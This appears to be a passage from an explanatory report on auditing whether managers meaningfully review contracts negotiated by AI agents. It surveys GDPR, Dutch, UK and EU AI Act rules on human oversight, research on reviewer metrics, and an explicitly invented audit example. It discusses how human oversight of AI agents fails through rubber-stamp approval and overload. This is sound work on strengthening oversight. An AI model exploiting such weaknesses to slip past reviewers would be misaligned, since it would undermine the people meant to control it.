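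These rules were written for decisions about people, such as refusing a loan or blocking a driver's account, and none of them settles whether a company has genuinely ratified a supply contract. A bank employee who reviews a loan refusal carelessly harms the applicant, whereas a manager who carelessly approves a supply contract harms their own employer. An auditor of negotiated agreements can still use the kinds of evidence that regulators ask for.

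### Token review under Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organization can avoid the restriction by involving a human, so it has a reason to add someone who approves everything. The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2017 to prevent this. Under the guidelines, an organization cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture" (quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention*, 2025).

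The EU's Court of Justice went further in its December 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores. Rijo explains that a score from one company can itself count as an automated decision if the bank that uses it "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee may make the final choice, but the score has largely determined it. By analogy, if managers nearly always follow a negotiating agent's recommendation, an auditor should examine the recommendation as closely as the approval.

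Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and argued that its employees had been involved in the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not convinced that their involvement had been much more than symbolic, and it applied Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber had to show what its reviewers contributed, not just that it had a review team.

A much larger case against Uber doesn't show how much human review would have been enough, because no one reviewed the decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined the company €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings,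 and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports the company's reply that its policies include human reviews. A written policy is weak evidence of real review because it describes what employees should do without showing whether they did it in a particular case.

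### What the Dutch regulator asks for

The Dutch regulator published its final guidance on human intervention in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarizes the requirements. Reviewers need genuine authority to override the algorithm, a manageable workload, enough knowledge of AI, and the freedom to consider factors that the algorithm ignores. The organization must document its policies, train its reviewers, and monitor metrics such as how often reviewers override the algorithm.

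In one example from the consultation draft of March 2025, a misplaced comma makes an amount look so large that an algorithm flags it as fraud, while a person would recognize the typing error. The draft therefore asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and whether they can correct its data. A manager who sees only the negotiating agent's summary has less information than the agent, so a company with that arrangement would struggle to answer.

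In another example, an intermediary that decides claims for insurers tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favor too often. The reviewers might study every claim and still lack the discretion to act on what they find. In a third example, a reviewer leaves a job interview convinced that the candidate is a poor leader, then sees that an algorithm has given the candidate a 9 for leadership. The reviewer starts to doubt their own judgment because they can't explain it as precisely as a number. A purchasing manager who feels vaguely uneasy about a mill might similarly defer to an agent that rates it 9 out of 10.

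The draft describes itself as a tool, not a checklist, because the right questions depend on the process. Override rates are the hardest part of the guidance to interpret, for the same reasons that apply to rejection rates.

### British law and the "red" candidates

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into British statute by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The change took effect on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes it as a move from a general ban with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards.

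The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, applied this definition to hiring in a March 2026 report. Under its test, in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, a person must be able to really influence the decision before it takes effect and have the "authority, discretion and competence" to change it. The decision is automated if the person applies the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate.

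Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that more than 30 employers cooperated voluntarily with the research. Most told the ICO that their software only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that it often made them. In the report's case study, the software marks each job applicant red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score, but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked "reject" each time.

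A similar case could arise with contracts. Suppose an agent labels 350 of 400 contracts "standard" and 50 "needs attention", and managers read only the 50. The company could truthfully describe a careful review process and produce 50 well-documented examples of it, even though managers had in effect approved the other 350 on the agent's label alone. To detect this, an auditor must sample contracts from each label separately. A training record also proves little by itself, since the manager in the original case had received the right instructions.

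The ICO also rejects the argument that designing a system or setting its criteria counts as human involvement in its decisions. That work happens before any individual decision, so it cannot change the outcome for a particular applicant. Under contract law, however, a bakery that tells its agent to accept any price below a limit may be bound by the result, even though nobody reviewed that contract. The agreement would rest on the mandate the bakery gave its agent, so the bakery should not count it as a reviewed approval.

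The report does not estimate how common rubber-stamping is. Employers' own survey answers are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84 percent of organizations using AI said they check its outputs, 67 percent reported significant checking, and only 2 percent reported no oversight. The two results are compatible because the samples differ. But the employers in the hiring study also believed their managers were reviewing candidates, which is a good reason not to accept such answers as proof.

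The ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions alongside the hiring report. Inside Privacy reports that, under the draft, reviewers should have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The consultation closed in May 2026, and the ICO planned to publish the final version in winter 2026. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on September 30, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On November 13, the regulator still called its guidance "forthcoming" in the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), so organizations were still working from a draft.

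More specific rules for AI agents may follow. The UK ICO has called for evidence on matters including logging, to inform a statutory code (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

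These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

An agent that buys flour is probably not a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. An agent that an employer uses to set terms of employment might be, because the Act's high-risk list includes certain decisions about working relationships. Even then, Article 14 would mainly require that oversight be possible, so a company could buy a system with a working stop button and employ managers who never use it.

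### Green's objection to oversight rules

Rules like these assume that a person with enough authority, time and training can catch the system's mistakes. But Ben Green, who surveys 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight the policies assign them. The policies may then do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm seem safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the employee who approved its output.

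Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review that justification.

AI agents may make the problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users often can't keep up, because they have to pursue their own goal while also granting permissions, checking the agent's accuracy and foreseeing the consequences of each step. In Anthropic's experiment, the professional testers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, which also fits Green's argument.

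Green was writing about government algorithms, and failure in one kind of review does not prove that every kind is impossible. A manager with one contract and a free afternoon is much better placed to review it than someone facing a hundred prompts. The Dutch guidance also answers part of Green's objection by addressing workload and interfaces. Green's more lasting contribution is to ask, before judging the reviewers, whether anyone could have done the job under the same conditions. If no one could, disciplining the managers would not fix the approval step.

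### Indicator lists for AI agents

Two papers offer ways for a company to measure real review. One, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026, working draft), proposes that financial firms describe each AI agent in a standard format and test whether the description is true. The format includes a scale of autonomy. At tier T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

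A firm cannot claim T2 just because its software requires approval. Its approval log must also show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the log consistently shows reflexive approval, the agent counts as T3 regardless of its settings. This sanction is sensible because the firm may keep using the agent but can no longer describe it as one whose actions people approve.

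A careful reviewer with an excellent agent may have little to edit or reject, so a firm that wanted to keep its T2 label might encourage pointless edits. Hsu and colleagues also suggest regularly testing reviewers with planted errors. They distinguish between results a firm only asserts, results it has tested itself, and results an independent assessor has tested. A catch rate should carry more weight if an independent assessor measured it.

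The other list comes from Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. It recommends tracking how long requests wait, how many approvals each reviewer gives per hour, how long they look at each request, how often they escalate or override, and how many deliberately inserted errors they detect. A company would use these figures to set a maximum workload. If the agents' requests exceed it, the company must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This partly meets Green's objection, since the company has to limit the task to what its reviewers can do.

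Reid and colleagues also propose two tests that would suit contracts well. In the first, a company has people re-evaluate past cases with plenty of time and resources, then compares the results with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. If managers catch 30 percent of bad terms in four minutes and 75 percent in an hour, most of their misses come from lack of time. In the second, reviewers try to reconstruct a finished process, including what happened, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have intervened. For example, a manager who approved a 4 percent discount could try to explain what the agent conceded to get it.

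*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says the evidence an organization checks should also include the reasons for rejections and the handling of exceptional cases. It warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the metrics.

| Text | Evidence of real review | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
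| Digital Policy Alert on the Dutch guidance | Authority, training, workload, documented policies, override rates | Final |
| ICO on hiring, with its draft guidance | Authority, discretion, competence and training, with attention to every applicant | Report published, guidance in draft |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to understand, override and stop the system | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
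| Hsu and colleagues | Approval times, edit and rejection rates, catch rate for inserted errors | Working draft |
| Reid and colleagues | Workload, viewing time, escalations, overrides, catch rate for inserted errors, reconstruction tests | Advice to organizations |

The legal texts mostly address whether reviewers have what they need to do the job, such as training and authority, while the two papers on AI agents also measure how well reviewers do it. An auditor needs both kinds of evidence, because a trained manager with full authority can still miss most bad terms, and even catching every one has no effect if the company ignores the manager's objections.

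### An invented audit of 400 contracts

The figures in this example are invented. A chain of bakeries lets an AI agent negotiate its supply contracts, and its purchasing managers approve or refuse each one. An auditor examines the 400 contracts from one year, plants one term in each of 40 additional test contracts, and later asks managers about one random term from each of 200 approved contracts.

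| Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Contracts rejected | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| Contracts amended | 24 of 400 (6%) |
| Median review time | 4 minutes for 9,000 words |
| Planted terms caught | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Unwelcome surprises | 18 of 200 sampled terms (9%) |

The rejection rate shows only that managers occasionally refuse contracts. The amendments show that someone objected to particular terms in 24 contracts, but that person may have been a lawyer or the supplier. Even if managers caused every amendment, they refused or changed at most 32 contracts, and these figures don't show how much attention they gave the other 368.

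Reading 9,000 words takes about 38 minutes, so four minutes is enough for about 11 percent of the text. If the contracts are all about the same length, the approving manager cannot have read the whole text of at least half of them. The managers may still have reviewed those contracts properly if the chain uses one template for all its suppliers and the software highlights whatever has changed. A contract with 900 new words would then take just under four minutes to review.

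The planted terms test this explanation if the auditor put them in the highlighted text. Managers missed 28 of the 40. The Wilson interval, often preferred to the simple margin of error for samples this small, puts the true catch rate between about 18 and 45 percent. Even at the top of that range, managers would miss more than half of such terms.

Some of the 12 catches may have been luck, if the auditor counted every objection to a test contract. Managers refused or changed at most 8 percent of ordinary contracts. Using 8 percent as the rate of chance objections, the correction for guessing lowers the catch rate to

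(0.30 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.24

The true correction is probably smaller, because some of the objections to ordinary contracts must have been justified.

The surprise rate covers terms that the agent did accept, so it avoids the managers' possible objection that the planted terms were unrealistic and the agent would never have accepted them. If the auditor accounted for the trade-offs of removing each term, at least 9 percent of the 392 approved contracts, or about 35, contained a bad term. The low rejection rate therefore cannot be explained by the agent almost never bringing back a bad contract.

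The surprises also provide a separate check on the catch rate. Managers dealt with bad terms in at most 32 contracts and let them through in at least 35, so the share of bad contracts that they caught was at most

32 / (32 + 35) ≈ 48%

Sampling error in the surprise rate could raise this limit to almost 60 percent. The real share is probably much lower, because the calculation treats every refusal and amendment as justified and the auditor looked at only one term per contract. The limit is looser than the planted test's result but consistent with it, and it comes from real contracts.

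The chain cannot rely on its managers' approval as evidence that they would have stopped a bad contract, because they let through most of the planted terms and many of the bad terms the agent introduced itself.

The managers caught more planted terms than they would have by objecting at random, so their approval depends on some terms, and they would not approve just anything. The figures don't show that the managers are lazy, since they may be overworked or have poor summaries. The figures also don't show which of the 392 approvals were rubber stamps, so anyone disputing a single contract would need evidence about that contract.

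### What to check after the first results

The five figures don't measure the managers' authority, which both the Dutch and the British regulators ask about, so the auditor should also test whether a refusal stops a contract. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, observes that a system can record a rejection and still allow execution, so a review works as a gate only if a rejection changes what happens next. The auditor could have a manager refuse a test contract and see whether the software withholds the signature. They should also check that none of the eight refused contracts took effect anyway, perhaps after someone resubmitted it to a different manager.

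The 28 missed terms deserve the most attention because the remedy depends on why they were missed. Suppose the auditor inserted the terms before the AI system wrote its summaries, and the results divide as follows.

| Did the summary mention the planted term? | Test contracts | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 15 | 10 (67%) |
| No | 25 | 2 (8%) |

These managers act on most of the bad terms that someone shows them, so the chain should fix its summaries first. If managers had caught about 30 percent in both groups, better summaries would probably change little. The auditor should also break down the results by manager and type of clause.

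Workload is the next likely cause. Reading all 400 contracts in full would take about 250 hours a year, while spending four minutes on each takes about 27. The auditor could repeat the planted test with different terms and allow an hour per contract, as Reid and colleagues suggest for past cases. If the catch rate rises to 75 percent, the chain needs more reviewers or fewer contracts that require approval. If it stays near 30 percent, extra time would be wasted, and the managers may need a lawyer's help to recognize bad terms.

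Without matched control contracts, the auditor has only a rough idea of how often managers object to acceptable terms. The 24 amendments still need to be coded by who caused them and whether they mattered. Managers should explain the eight refusals, and the auditor should find out who else read the contracts and whether other suppliers were available at the time. If the chain's own staff chose the planted terms, an outsider should repeat part of the test with different terms.

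The auditor may not have the budget for all of these checks. Testing the refusal button and sorting the 28 misses by summary require no new contracts and could take a day or two. The results could also change what the chain does next, which another year of approval logs probably would not.
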